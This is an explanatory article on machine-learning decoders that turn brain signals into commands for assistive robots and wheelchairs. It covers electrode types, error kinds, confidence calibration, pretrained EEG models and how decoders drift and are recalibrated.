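# Machine-learning decoding of brain signals for assistive robots and brain-computer interfaces: safety and user autonomy

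## Brain signals, decoders and the robots they control

A brain-computer interface (BCI) records a person's brain activity and turns it into commands for a device. For a long time the device was usually a cursor on a screen, but increasingly it is a machine that moves about a room, such as a wheelchair, a robot arm or a four-legged robot that fetches deliveries. A trained model called the decoder maps the recorded brain activity to a command, a movement or text. Often, other software then works out what the command was for and plans the robot's movements. A cursor that goes the wrong way wastes a second of the user's time, but a robot arm that does so while holding hot tea may burn someone. The safety of these systems therefore depends on how often each stage misinterprets the user's intention, and the user's control over their own actions depends on how much the software fills in what the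 brain signal does not specify.

### Who the users are

*Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Edelman, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes BCI research as aimed mainly at people who have lost muscle control but whose thinking is intact. Most have one of three conditions. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles, usually over a few years, and takes away speech as well as the use of the hands. A spinal cord injury in the neck cuts the brain off from the arms and legs but usually spares the voice. A brainstem stroke can take away nearly all movement within a day, in the worst cases leaving only eye movement.

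People need a working hand to use a touchscreen or joystick, a working arm to gesture, and clear speech to use a voice assistant. Someone with a neck injury can still ask a voice assistant to switch on the light, so a BCI adds little for that task. But voice commands are clumsy for continuous steering, and people with late ALS can no longer speak.

These people want the technology for more than food and drink. *A high-performance brain–computer interface for finger decoding and quadcopter game control* (Willsey, Shah and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of people with spinal cord injury in which 79% reported an unmet need for peer support and 63% for sport. The study's own participant, a 69-year-old man with only twitches left in his limbs, wanted first of all to fly a quadcopter.

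All of this is possible because neurons in the motor cortex, the strip of brain that controls voluntary movement, still fire when a paralysed person tries to move a hand.

### Recording from the scalp, the surface and the cortex

EEG (electroencephalography) records voltages from electrodes on the scalp. Fluid and skull blur and weaken cortical signals before they reach the electrodes, and Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, attribute the method's core limits to this blurring and weakening. Blinks, muscles and nearby wiring also add noise. But EEG is cheap and requires no surgery. *Advancing stroke rehabilitation*, a June 2026 review, reports only mild headaches, tired eyes and some reddened skin as side effects.

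Electrodes on the brain's surface record signals that haven't passed through the skull. They cover more of the brain than electrodes pushed into the cortex, but in less detail. The Chinese NEO implant, a coin-sized device described in China Daily's *BCI implant offers hope to paralyzed patients* (2026), rests on the brain's protective outer layer and detects the intention to move a hand, which is enough to control a robotic glove. Doctors can implant the Stentrode, made by the American company Synchron, without opening the skull by threading it through the jugular vein to a large blood vessel beside the motor cortex. The device has 16 electrodes, according to *Brain-computer interface*, an April 2026 overview for clinicians. Edelman and colleagues point out that its position mostly limits it to detecting commands meant for the feet.

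Electrodes inside the cortex provide the richest signal because they are close enough to pick up single neurons. The Utah array, a silicon chip with 96 electrodes, is the usual device. In a study by Willsey and colleagues, a participant with two of these arrays moved three groups of virtual fingers in four independent dimensions, and hit 76 targets a minute once he was used to the task. By contrast, an EEG user typically chooses from a menu or produces a few distinct commands one at a time.

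Researchers long worried that such arrays would fail within a few years. The best evidence so far that many last longer is a study of 20 arrays in 14 people, published in November 2026 by the team behind BrainGate, a long-running American implant trial. Infobae's *Implantes cerebrales en personas con parálisis siguieron captando señales* (2026) reports that the arrays kept recording for up to 7.3 years. On average, 35.6% of electrodes picked up single neurons, and that share fell by only 7 percentage points over the recording period. However, three arrays lost much of their signal in the first year. Of the 14 arrays the team tested for decoding, only three exceeded 70% of the accuracy of able-bodied people using a mouse. All of those tests used a cursor on a screen, so they provide little evidence of how well the arrays would work for steering an arm.

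The surgical risks of different implants are hard to rank. *Interim Safety Profile From the Feasibility Study of the BrainGate Neural Interface* reports 68 device-related adverse events over 12,203 days of implantation in 14 people. Six were serious, or about one for every five and a half years of use. Most of the 68 were skin irritation around the connector that passes through the scalp, and none required surgeons to remove an implant. For electrodes under the brain's outer membrane, *Advancing stroke rehabilitation* reports infection rates of 1–3% and rates of bleeding with symptoms of 0–4%. These are percentages of patients and vary with how long the electrodes stay in, while the BrainGate figures are events per day over years, so comparing them would not show which implant is safer. The kinds of injury to expect do differ. For electrodes that enter brain tissue, *Clinical safety assessment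 of implanted brain-computer interfaces* includes damage to small vessels, swelling and seizures among the risks to monitor.

### How a user produces a signal

Motor imagery is imagining a movement without making it. A resting motor cortex produces rhythms at roughly 8 to 13 and 14 to 30 cycles a second. When a person moves the right hand, or imagines moving it, those rhythms weaken over the left side of the brain. A decoder compares their strength across the scalp and outputs "right hand" or "left hand". The designer chooses what each output does, such as turning a wheelchair or closing a gripper, and the action need not resemble the imagined movement.

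People with paralysis often attempt a movement instead of imagining it, and implant studies rely on these attempts. Willsey and colleagues asked their participant to try to bend his fingers in time with an animated hand, then trained the decoder by matching his attempts to the hand's movements. EEG also shows a slow voltage shift around the start of a movement, called the movement-related cortical potential. Participants in one project that used this signal reported that the task took little effort, but Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that its success rate is modest and that false positives need to be reduced.

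Two other signals depend on a display. The P300 is a bump in the EEG that appears about 300 milliseconds after a rare event the person was waiting for. The classic display is a grid of letters or pictures whose rows and columns flash in random order while the user attends to one cell. Most flashes miss that cell, so the ones that include it are rare enough to evoke a P300. The user's choice is the cell where the row and column that evoked a P300 cross. The other signal, the steady-state visual evoked potential (SSVEP), is a response to flicker. Each option on the screen flickers at its own rate, and the user's visual cortex oscillates at the rate of the option they attend to. SSVEP systems can distinguish more than 100 options.

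More people can use evoked signals than motor imagery. Wang and colleagues cite a comparison in which 53.7% of participants could not adequately control a motor-imagery BCI, against about 10% for either display-based method, and nobody failed at all three. But evoked signals require a display, users often have to be able to direct their gaze, and they can choose only from the options on the screen. Motor imagery lets users start whenever they like, but the decoder must continuously distinguish imagery from idling.

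Results from healthy volunteers can greatly overstate how well a decoder will work for patients. Wang and colleagues describe a robotic glove for stroke rehabilitation, controlled by motor imagery combined with visual flicker, that classified commands with 95.8% accuracy in 12 healthy people and 63.3% in nine stroke patients. A stroke may damage the tissue that produces the signal, so the drop could be smaller after a spinal injury. The result is still a reason to check whether any reported accuracy came from patients or healthy volunteers.

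### One drink of water, stage by stage

Suppose a woman with ALS wears an EEG cap and wants a drink. Her screen shows eight pictures, one of them a glass. In the recording stage, the cap samples the voltage at her scalp hundreds of times a second, and software filters out as much of the interference from her blinks as it can. The pictures flash, the glass evokes a brain response called a P300, and the decoder scores all eight pictures and outputs "glass".

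Goal formulation is the process by which a user's signals come to specify a task for the robot. In this example, "glass" leaves open which cup to use, where to fill it, and whether to bring it to her lips or put it down within a carer's reach. Most of the specification comes from somewhere other than her brain. A designer may have fixed it in advance, or a copilot, an AI component that infers the goal from context, may supply it. The robot then locates the cup with a camera, plans a path and closes its gripper. If the arm heads for the wrong cup, she has to notice and needs some way to object. Her view of the arm is the feedback stage, the only point at which she can check whether the robot is doing what she wants.

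The alternative is to decode only the user's intended movements, not the goal behind them. Marks, writing for UC San Francisco, describes an experiment there in which a paralysed man with electrodes on the surface of his brain used a robot arm to fetch a cup from a closed cabinet and bring it to a water dispenser. A user who steers like this sees each error as it happens and corrects the next movement, so the software has less to infer. But steering takes effort and attention, and delays must be short because a late correction makes things worse. Designers choose between these approaches by setting the automation level, which is how much of a task the robot decides and does without the user.

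### Four kinds of error

The woman with the cap can come to grief in four ways.

| Error | What she means | What the decoder outputs | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong command | Water | Blanket | Fetches a blanket |
| Missed command | Water | Nothing | Stays still |
| Unintended activation | Nothing, she is watching a film | Water | Sets off for the cup |
| Right command, wrong interpretation | Water on the table, for later | Water | Lifts the cup to her lips |

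How much each one matters depends on the command. Missing "water" is a nuisance; missing "stop" on a wheelchair could break a leg.

Published accuracy figures capture some of these errors much better than others. In most tests the experimenter cues the user to intend one of the available commands, and accuracy is the percentage of trials in which the decoder picks it. Such tests leave out the hours when the user intends no command, which is when unintended activations accumulate. Even a decoder that checks for a command once a second and wrongly detects one in only one check in a thousand would activate the robot more than three times an hour. In a misinterpretation, the decoder has picked the right command, so decoder accuracy does not count the error and better electrodes would not fix it.

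In July 2026, the American company Neuralink showed a wheelchair that the user steers with a cursor laid over live video from the chair. If the user relaxes or loses concentration, the cursor drifts back to the centre and the chair slows to a halt. The design sensibly treats the absence of a command as "stop", but it offers no protection when the decoder maps stray brain activity to "forward". El Español's *Elon Musk logra un gran hito* (2026) therefore overstates the safeguard's effect when it credits it with removing the risk of abrupt or involuntary movement.

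### What exists in 2026

One implant of this kind is on the market. China's regulator approved NEO on 13 March 2026, after a test on 32 patients, and surgeons in Shanghai implanted the first commercial unit in July. NEO controls a robotic glove worn on the user's own hand. The US regulator, the FDA, has not approved any BCI for general use, so Americans can get implants only through trials.

Neuralink had implanted 26 people by the end of June and more than 30 by 25 November, when it announced FDA permission for a pivotal trial, the large study required before a device can be sold. According to Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026), the trial will test how well people with ALS control digital devices. A much smaller study, *CONVOY*, tests control of robots and has an enrolment of three. Barrow Neurological Institute's *Barrow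 Patient Begins to Reclaim Independence With Neuralink Robotic Arm* describes the first participant to use the study's robot arm, a man with a spinal cord injury. A wheelchair appeared in a company video, which does not show how many attempts went wrong.

The hardware still fails. In 2024, several electrode threads slipped out of the brain of Neuralink's first volunteer within weeks, and he lost control of the cursor until the company changed its decoding software. Infobae's *Synchron, rival de Neuralink, frenó las pruebas de su implante cerebral* (2026) reports that Synchron paused trials of its second-generation Stentrode in November 2026 because of a faulty cable, though it had found no safety problem.

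The most ambitious robot work with implants comes from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where a team implanted devices in two paralysed patients, one in June 2025 and the other in October. Xinhua's *Chinese researchers achieve progress in clinical trial of brain-computer interface* (2025) reports that one patient steered a wheelchair through his neighbourhood and sent a robot dog to collect a food delivery. In the same trial, a robot arm grasped a cup for a drink. The researchers put the delay from brain signal to action at under 100 milliseconds. They announced the results at a press briefing, and neither Xinhua nor China Daily's *Breakthrough in BMI tech aids patients* (2025) gives an error rate. The team's claim to the first wheelchair controlled by thought alone can be true only for implants, if at all, because Edelman and colleagues had listed wheelchairs among BCI-controlled devices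 months before the first operation. The published evidence is stronger for cursors and speech. NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak*, for example, describes an implant that a man has used to talk in his own home.

Companies now demonstrate EEG-controlled robots at trade shows. In Shanghai in July 2026, a person wearing a BrainCo headset thought about grabbing a cap, and a robot arm picked it up. Wessling (2026), in *BrainCo demonstrates brain-controlled robot AI platform*, repeats the company's figure of under 200 milliseconds for the whole process but doesn't report accuracy or the number of attempts. If the headset relied on motor imagery, 200 milliseconds would hold only about two cycles of the slower rhythm, so the figure probably leaves out the time needed to collect enough signal. A larger problem is that the demonstration doesn't show how much of the task the brain signals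 controlled. BrainCo's software breaks the decoded intention into steps, and the robot's own systems carry them out. If the arm could already find and grasp a cap, it would have performed just as well with only a "go" signal from the wearer's brain.

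## How a neural network turns brain signals into commands

Most recent EEG decoders are neural networks that take short windows of filtered signal and compute a probability for each command. A separate rule then determines when those probabilities are good enough to move a robot. A team at the University of Freiburg built such a system in 2017 and 2018. Its network is dated, but the team also published the decision rule, so readers can trace how a signal becomes a command.

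### From voltages to probabilities

*Acting Thoughts* (Burget, Fiederer and colleagues, 2017) describes a mobile robot that fetches cups, pours drinks and serves them. The user picks tasks from an on-screen menu with the commands "up", "down", "select" and "back". EEG can't reliably distinguish someone thinking "up" from someone thinking "down", so the researchers paired each command with a mental task that produces a recognisable pattern. Users imagined tapping the fingers of their right hand for "select", imagined moving their toes for "down", mentally rotated an object for "back", thought up words for "up", and rested to give no command.

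The software first discarded frequencies above 40 cycles a second, which keeps the motor rhythms and removes a lot of muscle noise. It then cut the recording from 64 electrodes into windows of about two seconds, or 522 samples per electrode. Each window started one sample after the last, so about three seconds of recording provided 239 training examples. Because these examples are near copies, the network learns far less from them than it would from 239 separate attempts.

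The network's first layers apply convolutions. A convolution over time slides a short list of weights along each electrode's signal. At every position, it multiplies each weight by the corresponding voltage and adds up the results. If the weights trace a wave at ten cycles a second, the output swings widely wherever the signal contains that rhythm. A convolution over electrodes then combines signals from across the scalp using a second set of weights, perhaps positive over the left motor cortex and negative over the right. Both sets of weights start out random, and training adjusts them.

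The Freiburg team joined two networks. The shallow one has a single round of convolution, squares the result and averages it over time, which gives roughly the strength of a rhythm. That suits motor imagery, where the main clue is a rhythm getting weaker. The deep one has four rounds, each working on the output of the round before, and can pick up patterns that aren't simple changes in strength. A final layer combines the features from both and computes a score *z* for each of the five tasks. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

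p(task k) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_5)]

During training, a picture on the screen cues each task, so the brain signals can be labelled with the correct task. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the cued task. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, while a probability of 0.05 gives a loss of 3.0, so confident mistakes produce by far the largest losses. The software calculates how each weight affects the loss, adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats this over the whole training set up to 100 times.

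The team collected its training data inside the menu that participants would later use because, in its experience, accuracy drops sharply when training conditions differ from real use. The menu moved as if participants were controlling it, with deliberate errors in one of every five actions for realism. On 20 minutes of recordings held back from training, the network identified the task 63.0% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It most often confused the hand task with the feet task, and therefore "select" with "down". When it misclassified rest, it most often labeled it as feet, so an idle user was more likely to move the highlight down, a fairly harmless error, than to select something.

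### Waiting until the predictions agree

A robot that acted on single windows at 63% accuracy would do the wrong thing more than a third of the time. It could make fewer errors by waiting until several windows agree. If errors are independent between windows and spread evenly over the other four tasks, two windows agree on the right task 39.7% of the time and on the same wrong task 3.4% of the time. A decoder that acts only when both windows agree would be right in 92% of the cases where it acts, but it would have to keep waiting more than half the time. The real gain is smaller because overlapping windows share most of their signal and so many of their errors.

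Freiburg's rule is a statistical version of this idea. In live use, the network produced new probabilities every half second, and a buffer held up to 14 sets of them, covering seven seconds. Once the buffer held two sets, the software picked the task with the highest average probability and ran a t-test, which checks whether an average differs from a reference value by more than the variation among readings would likely explain. If the result was significant, the software issued the command and emptied the buffer. Otherwise, it waited for another set.

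The team first required a significance level of p < 0.1, then relaxed it to p < 0.2 because the stricter level took disproportionately long to reach. If the first two probabilities for "select" are 0.45 and 0.75, a standard two-sided test against the team's reference value of 0.05 gives t = 3.7. With two readings, t must exceed 3.1 under the relaxed rule and 6.3 under the strict rule, so the system issues the command only under the relaxed rule. Under the strict rule, a third reading of 0.60 would trigger the command half a second later, while a reading of 0.10 would keep the system waiting and avoid a command the user may not have intended.

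A weakness of the test is that it depends more on how steady the readings are than on how high they are. Readings of 0.30 and 0.31 pass easily at either level, even though both put the probability of "select" below one in three.

Burget and colleagues counted 76.7% of menu actions as correct in their first live tests, which had four healthy participants. The pace was about nine seconds per action, which is tolerable for choosing from a menu but far too slow for steering a wheelchair through a doorway.

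### Decoding continuous movement from implants

Implant decoders for movement usually output a velocity many times a second instead of picking from a list. Their typical input is a spike count, the number of times neurons near each electrode fired in the last few hundredths of a second. Willsey and colleagues used a related measure from 192 electrodes called spike-band power, the strength of the signal at the frequencies where spikes appear. Their network applied a convolution over recent time, passed the result through ordinary layers and output a velocity for each group of fingers. The main alternative is a recurrent network, which carries a running summary of earlier activity from one step to the next and so doesn't need a window of fixed length.

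The network was first trained on the participant's attempts to follow an animated hand. He then controlled the hand himself while the software refined the network, treating any decoded movement away from the target as an error. This method works only when the software has been given the target, which it wouldn't be in someone's kitchen.

Decoded velocities jitter, and many implant systems smooth them with a Kalman filter. The filter predicts the next velocity from the last one, then corrects the prediction with the new reading. In its simplest form:

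new estimate = prediction + K × (reading − prediction)

The gain K lies between 0 and 1 and is lower when readings are noisy. If the filter predicts a speed of 10 cm a second, the reading is 20 cm a second and K is 0.3, the hand moves at 13 cm a second. A low gain removes jitter but makes the hand slow to stop, so designers have to balance speed against errors, as with the Freiburg buffer.

Continuous decoders overshoot and wobble, but they seldom make an outright wrong choice. When Willsey's participant controlled two finger movements, he hovered around each target for 0.22 seconds before settling on it, compared with 0.60 seconds when he controlled four. A gripper that wobbled that much could spill a full glass.

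### What deep networks and pretraining add

Common spatial patterns (CSP) was the standard method before deep learning and is still common. It finds weighted combinations of electrodes whose signal varies a lot during one mental task and little during another. A simple linear classifier then separates the tasks. A shallow network learns something similar, except that CSP calculates its weights directly instead of finding them by trial and error.

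*Uncertainty Quantification for Motor Imagery BCI* (Suurmeijer, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) compared common spatial patterns (CSP) with a shallow convolutional network on four public motor-imagery datasets, training and testing on data from the same person. The network scored modestly higher on three datasets, by 5 to 7 percentage points, and 5 points lower on the fourth. It took 28 seconds to train on a laptop, compared with less than one second for CSP.

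Pretrained decoders, often called foundation models, are first trained on hundreds or thousands of hours of unlabelled EEG, usually by filling in hidden parts of the recording. Developers then adapt the network to a task with a much smaller labelled dataset. In *EEG-FM-Compass*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) counted 55 such models, two-thirds of them from 2025 or 2026. For a disabled user, the attraction would be a decoder that needs only a few minutes of calibration.

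The most favourable evidence for pretrained models comes from *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which tested 30 of them on 57 tasks. They beat single-purpose networks on most of the tasks. Increasing the pretraining data from 600 to 30,000 hours, without changing the network, raised average performance by 6.7 points on people whose data the network had trained on and by 4.2 points on new people. Bigger networks weren't consistently better.

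But pretraining helped least when labelled data was scarce, which is when a new user would most need it. It improved results by an average of 0.4% with only 2% of the labelled training data, and by 8.2% with all of it. The tasks also range from sleep staging to emotion recognition, so a good average is weak evidence that a model can control a robot. Chen and colleagues compared pretraining with 25 other models, but 24 of them were neural networks, so the study hardly tests it against methods like CSP.

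Other evaluations found less benefit from pretraining. *NeuralBench* (Banville, d'Ascoli and colleagues, 2026) covered 94 datasets and found pretrained models only marginally better than those without pretraining. One network with 150,000 weights and no pretraining ranked third overall, above a pretrained model with 40 million. Model rankings also varied widely between motor-imagery datasets, so a developer who tests on only one can easily choose one that favors their model. Liu and colleagues, who included common spatial patterns (CSP) in their comparison, found that decoders trained from scratch remained competitive on many tasks.

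Decoders seem to perform less well on motor imagery. In *Matched-Input Estimates Differ in Sign Across Architectures*, Zhou and Roy (2026) trained decoders to distinguish four imagined movements, using one session from each of nine people, and tested them on another session.

| Decoder | Training | Accuracy (guessing gives 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| ShallowConvNet | From scratch | 69.6% |
| ATCNet | From scratch | 65.6% |
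| EEG Conformer | From scratch | 53.1% |
| CBraMod | Pretrained, then all weights adapted | 48.0% |
| CBraMod | Pretrained, only the last layer adapted | 39.3% |
| CBraMod | Same network without pretraining | 34.1% |
| LaBraM | Pretrained, only the last layer adapted | 33.2% |

Pretraining helped CBraMod, which scored 14 points lower without it. Even with pretraining, it scored lower than every network designed for motor imagery for all nine people. On a second dataset with only two movements, the gap was much smaller, with 80.9% for CBraMod and 84.6% for the best alternative. Zhou and Roy tested only two pretrained models, and newer ones such as *INCEPT* may do better. *Taming foundation model with invariance-oriented pre-training for broad-spectrum EEG analysis* (2026), which introduces INCEPT, reports that it matched purpose-built networks on another motor-imagery dataset with only its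 last layer adapted, while earlier pretrained models scored well below them. For now, someone building a motor-imagery wheelchair has little reason to prefer a pretrained decoder to a small network trained on the user's own data.

### Whether good scores on recordings carry over to live control

All of these comparisons use recordings, so the decoder doesn't control a device and the person never sees its output. Live users can see errors and adapt, which should improve performance, but distraction, tiredness and annoyance may reduce it.

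The Freiburg network's accuracy rose from 63.0% on recordings to 76.9% live, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable. The team kept retraining the network in between. It also judged live accuracy from video, inferring what participants meant from the instructions they had received, and discarded 38 of 133 runs because of technical problems. If the team numbered its participants consistently, the person with the lowest accuracy on recordings improved from 49.2% to 76.8% live, while another improved only from 58.8% to 63.8%, though over just three runs.

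In a better-controlled comparison, Willsey and colleagues trained one decoder for two finger movements and another for four, then ran each on brain recordings made while the participant was using the other. The outputs correlated at only about 0.7, which suggests that the decoders should feel quite different to use. Yet on the same live task, the participant reached targets in 1.11 seconds with one and 1.21 seconds with the other, a difference that could be due to chance. He was probably compensating for the decoders' differences as he used them.

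Accuracy can also drop sharply on data the network wasn't trained on, even before anyone tries live control. In *Gated Uncertainty-Aware Runtime Dual Invariants for Neural Signal-Controlled Robotics* (2025), a small network called EEGNet correctly classified 72.3% of its training data, 58.2% of the data used to tune it and 46.0% of the test data. Live control probably requires a decoder that scores well on new recordings, but scoring a few points higher than another decoder is weak evidence that users will do better with the higher-scoring one.

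### Confidence, and signals unlike the training data

A decoder's confidence is the probability that it gives to its chosen command. Confidence is well calibrated if commands issued at 70% confidence turn out right 70% of the time. The usual measure sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

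A robot needs a confidence threshold for acting on a decoded command. Let W be the harm from acting on a wrong command and M the harm from ignoring a right one. Acting makes sense when the decoder's confidence exceeds W / (W + M). For tipping a cup of hot tea, where a mistake might be nine times worse than a delay, the threshold is 90%. For "stop", where ignoring a right command might be nine times worse than stopping by mistake, it is 10%. These thresholds work only if the decoder's confidence matches its accuracy, which is not the case if it reports 90% confidence but is right only 60% of the time.

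Cross-entropy training tends to make a network overconfident. The loss keeps falling as the probability of the right answer approaches 1, even after the network classifies every training example correctly. With only a few hundred examples per person, a network can almost memorise them and then keep raising its confidence. Suurmeijer and colleagues found that their deep networks were overconfident. CSP, a classical method, was better calibrated than the single convolutional network on three of the four datasets. A second classical method, which compares patterns of correlation between electrodes, was underconfident.

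Temperature scaling corrects overconfidence with little computation by dividing all the scores by one number, T, before the softmax. If two commands have scores 5 points apart, the softmax gives the leader 99.3%. With T = 5, the gap shrinks to 1 and the leader gets 73%. Accuracy doesn't change because the ranking stays the same. In Zhou and Roy's tests, the average T was 3.5 to 9.5 for pretrained models with only their last layer adapted, and about 1.03 for a purpose-built network. After scaling, CBraMod was as well calibrated as the models it was compared with. It was still wrong about half the time on four movements, but its confidence now reflected that error rate.

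Temperature scaling does not help much with signals that look nothing like the training data, because the temperature is fitted on ordinary trials. A softmax divides 100% among the commands the network was trained on, so it can't output "none of these". If the user clenches their jaw, the voltage may swing far beyond anything in the training set. The shallow Freiburg network squares its filtered signal, so a swing three times as large produces a feature nine times as large. Larger features tend to push the scores further apart, and the softmax turns a wide gap into near-certainty. Adding rest as a class, as the Freiburg team did, covers sitting still in a laboratory but not coughing, laughing or arguing with a carer.

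*Uncertainty Quantification for cross-subject Motor Imagery classification* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Data uncertainty comes from noisy or ambiguous signals, and only better recordings or better mental tasks can reduce it. Model uncertainty comes from a lack of similar training examples. Softmax probabilities give a rough estimate of data uncertainty but largely do not capture model uncertainty.

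Developers can train an ensemble of several networks from different random starting weights, expecting them to agree on familiar signals and disagree on unfamiliar ones. The results so far conflict. Suurmeijer and colleagues found ensembles of five networks worse calibrated than a single network on all four datasets. In *Confidence-Aware Neural Decoding of Overt Speech from EEG* (2025), calibration improved as the ensemble grew to 32 networks and beyond. Suurmeijer's team acknowledges that it didn't test artefacts or brain activity unrelated to the task, which is where an ensemble should be most useful and where a robot most needs a warning.

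### Letting the decoder abstain

A decoder that can measure its own uncertainty can abstain when that uncertainty is high, so that the robot receives no command. Of the studies reviewed in *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* (2023), 34% used uncertainty to reject difficult samples.

In tests on recorded brain signals, decoders were more accurate when they could abstain on low-confidence samples. On the hardest of Suurmeijer's four datasets, one of the classical decoders rose from under 60% accuracy to over 80% when it rejected the 70% of samples with the lowest confidence. In the speech study, participants said one of 13 words aloud, and the decoder predicted which word it was. Its accuracy was 70.9% when it classified every sample and 87.0% when it classified only the half with the highest confidence. Because participants spoke aloud, activity from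 their face muscles may have contributed to both figures.

A decoder that rejects 70% of attempts needs more than three attempts per command on average, so a four-second attempt becomes a wait of about 13 seconds. Even then, almost one command in five is wrong at 80% accuracy. Suurmeijer's team, which tested all of this offline, suggests that a selective decoder might make users feel more in control, but a user who gets no response after three tries could just as easily conclude that the device is broken.

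Abstention also helps least for the people whose signals are decoded least accurately, because accuracy after rejection depends largely on accuracy before it. Accuracy varies widely between people. The convolutional network in Suurmeijer and colleagues' study averaged 71.8% on one dataset, with a standard deviation of 17 points between individuals. If the scores were roughly bell-shaped, about one person in six would score below 55% and another one in six above 89%. Even among Freiburg's four healthy volunteers, live accuracy ranged from 63.8% to 84.1%. These gaps are much larger than the 5 to 7 points that separate a deep network from CSP, so an average score is a poor guide to any one patient's accuracy. Training on other people's data doesn't solve the problem either. When Banville and colleagues trained motor-imagery decoders on some people and tested them on others, the results were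 often close to those of a dummy model that always gives the same answer.

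## Why decoders lose accuracy over days and how they are recalibrated

A decoder trained on the user's own data still loses accuracy over days or weeks, because the brain signals that accompany a given intention do not stay the same. Researchers call this drift. If nobody corrects for it, activity that moved a robot arm left in March may move it upwards in April. Recalibration corrects for drift, but it either takes up the user's time or relies on software estimates of what the user wanted.

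### What changes from one day to the next

With EEG, taking the cap off at night and putting it back on in the morning causes drift, because each electrode ends up in a slightly different place with slightly different contact. The Freiburg team therefore treated every fitting as a new session and adapted its network using only data recorded since that fitting.

Implanted electrodes can shift in the tissue, nearby neurons can die or drop out of the recording, and the hardware wears out. Hahn, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term performance of intracortical microelectrode arrays in 14 BrainGate clinical trial participants*, found that spikes became smaller over the years, possibly because the electrodes' insulation was degrading. Background noise shrank at a similar rate, so decoding held up on average. Some losses were sudden. After one participant knocked the connector on her skull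 against a headboard, her array picked up fewer neurons and only partly recovered.

Changes in the user can also affect a decoder's accuracy. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, followed a man with ALS who used a speech decoder at home, and found that fatigue affected its accuracy. He also switched from trying to voice his words to mouthing them silently, which took less effort but produced different brain activity. Medication can also change EEG signals. Benzodiazepines, which doctors sometimes prescribe for muscle spasms, strengthen the faster of the two motor rhythms that motor-imagery decoders use. Some researchers suspect that very late ALS weakens the motor cortex signal. Hahn's team saw no clear link between signal quality and remaining movement in six participants with ALS, but none was completely locked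 in.

These causes affect a decoder in two ways, which Wilson, Stein and colleagues measured separately in *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces*. A neuron's baseline firing rate can shift within minutes. If it rises from 20 to 30 spikes a second at rest, the decoder treats the extra spikes as intention and pulls the cursor constantly in one direction. Software can fix this by subtracting the new average, without knowing what the user wants. Subtracting the average doesn't fix changes in a neuron's tuning, which can happen over days. For example, a neuron that fired most for rightward movement can start to fire most for upward movement.

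### How much accuracy a fixed decoder loses

Wilson and colleagues analysed 73 sessions recorded over five years from one man with a spinal cord injury. They measured accuracy with R², the share of the variation in his intended movement that the decoder's output explained. Decoders tested in the session they were trained on had a median R² of 0.39. When they were tested one to two weeks later, the median was 0.21, even after correction for baseline shifts. Without that correction, the shifts added a constant bias to the decoder's output, with a median size of 0.79 times the signal he produced at full effort. A robot arm with the same bias would move at about four-fifths of full speed while its user did nothing.

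Other people's signals seem to drift more slowly. In eight of the 11 usable arrays that Hahn and colleagues examined, tuning on days less than a month apart had a correlation above 0.6. Wilson's team acknowledges that its participant's signals may be unusually unstable. Drift also doesn't always get worse with time. In live tests with Wilson's participant, a fixed decoder took 6.8 seconds per target on day 14 but only 3.6 seconds on day 28, so a decline over two weeks doesn't prove that an implant is failing.

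The loss for EEG is harder to isolate. Zhou and Roy tested their motor-imagery decoders on a different session from the one used for training, so the scores include any loss of accuracy from the change of session but don't measure it separately.

### Calibrating with known targets

During calibration, the user tries to follow on-screen instructions, such as moving a cursor to a green dot, so the software can label every moment of the recording with what the user intended. The user can't do anything else in the meantime. The man in Card's study spent an average of 16.9 minutes a day calibrating his cursor when it used a simple linear decoder. A recurrent network trained on up to 44 earlier sessions cut this to 9.2 minutes and gave him working control after less than a minute.

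The labels are only right if the user follows the prompts, which is hard for someone who is tired or in pain. Calibration also can't correct for drift that happens later in the day. A good calibration score can be misleading too. When Card and colleagues changed the cursor's speed settings, the man became better at stopping on small buttons, but his calibration scores didn't show this because the calibration targets were large. A wheelchair user could have the opposite problem and calibrate well in an open room but then hit a door frame.

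### Seven months with a robot arm

Developers can also train a decoder on data from enough different days that it learns how the signals drift. Researchers at UC San Francisco used this approach to let a paralysed man fetch a cup from a cabinet with a robot arm. He had lost speech and movement after a brainstem stroke, and had a grid of 128 electrodes on the surface of his brain. Each electrode sums the activity of a large population of neurons, so losing a few neurons matters less than it does for electrodes inside the cortex.

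In the preprint *Flexible regulation of representations on a drifting manifold*, Natraj, Seko and colleagues (2023) measured how a participant's brain signals drifted as he imagined the same set of movements on ten different days. A classifier identified which day a recording came from 91% of the time, but did no better than chance once the researchers subtracted each day's average activity. Drift had shifted the patterns for all the movements together, leaving the differences between them largely intact. A decoder trained on all ten days could therefore find boundaries between movements that still worked on later days.

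The man controlled the arm by imagining movements of different body parts. Imagining moving his right or left thumb pushed the arm in opposite directions along one axis. His head and left leg controlled the second axis in the same way, and his lips and tongue controlled the third. Imagining moving both middle fingers switched control to the gripper, which he then closed by imagining moving his right thumb and opened by imagining moving his left. Each decoded movement gave the arm a brief push that faded, so the arm slowed when he stopped imagining. No software helped him aim or grasp.

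In the main task, the participant picked up an object and placed it at one of four corners of a wall. With the decoder's weights fixed, he succeeded in 93.75% of attempts in the first month and 75.7% after that, and the median time rose from 69 to 95 seconds. Eight minutes of recalibration raised his success rate to 100%. The researchers ran this task on only eight days before recalibrating, with none between day 40 and day 210, so the 75.7% mostly reflects the fifth and sixth weeks. In a second task, which covers part of that gap, he had to turn an object before placing it, and his median success rate was 90% over four days between day 77 and day 203.

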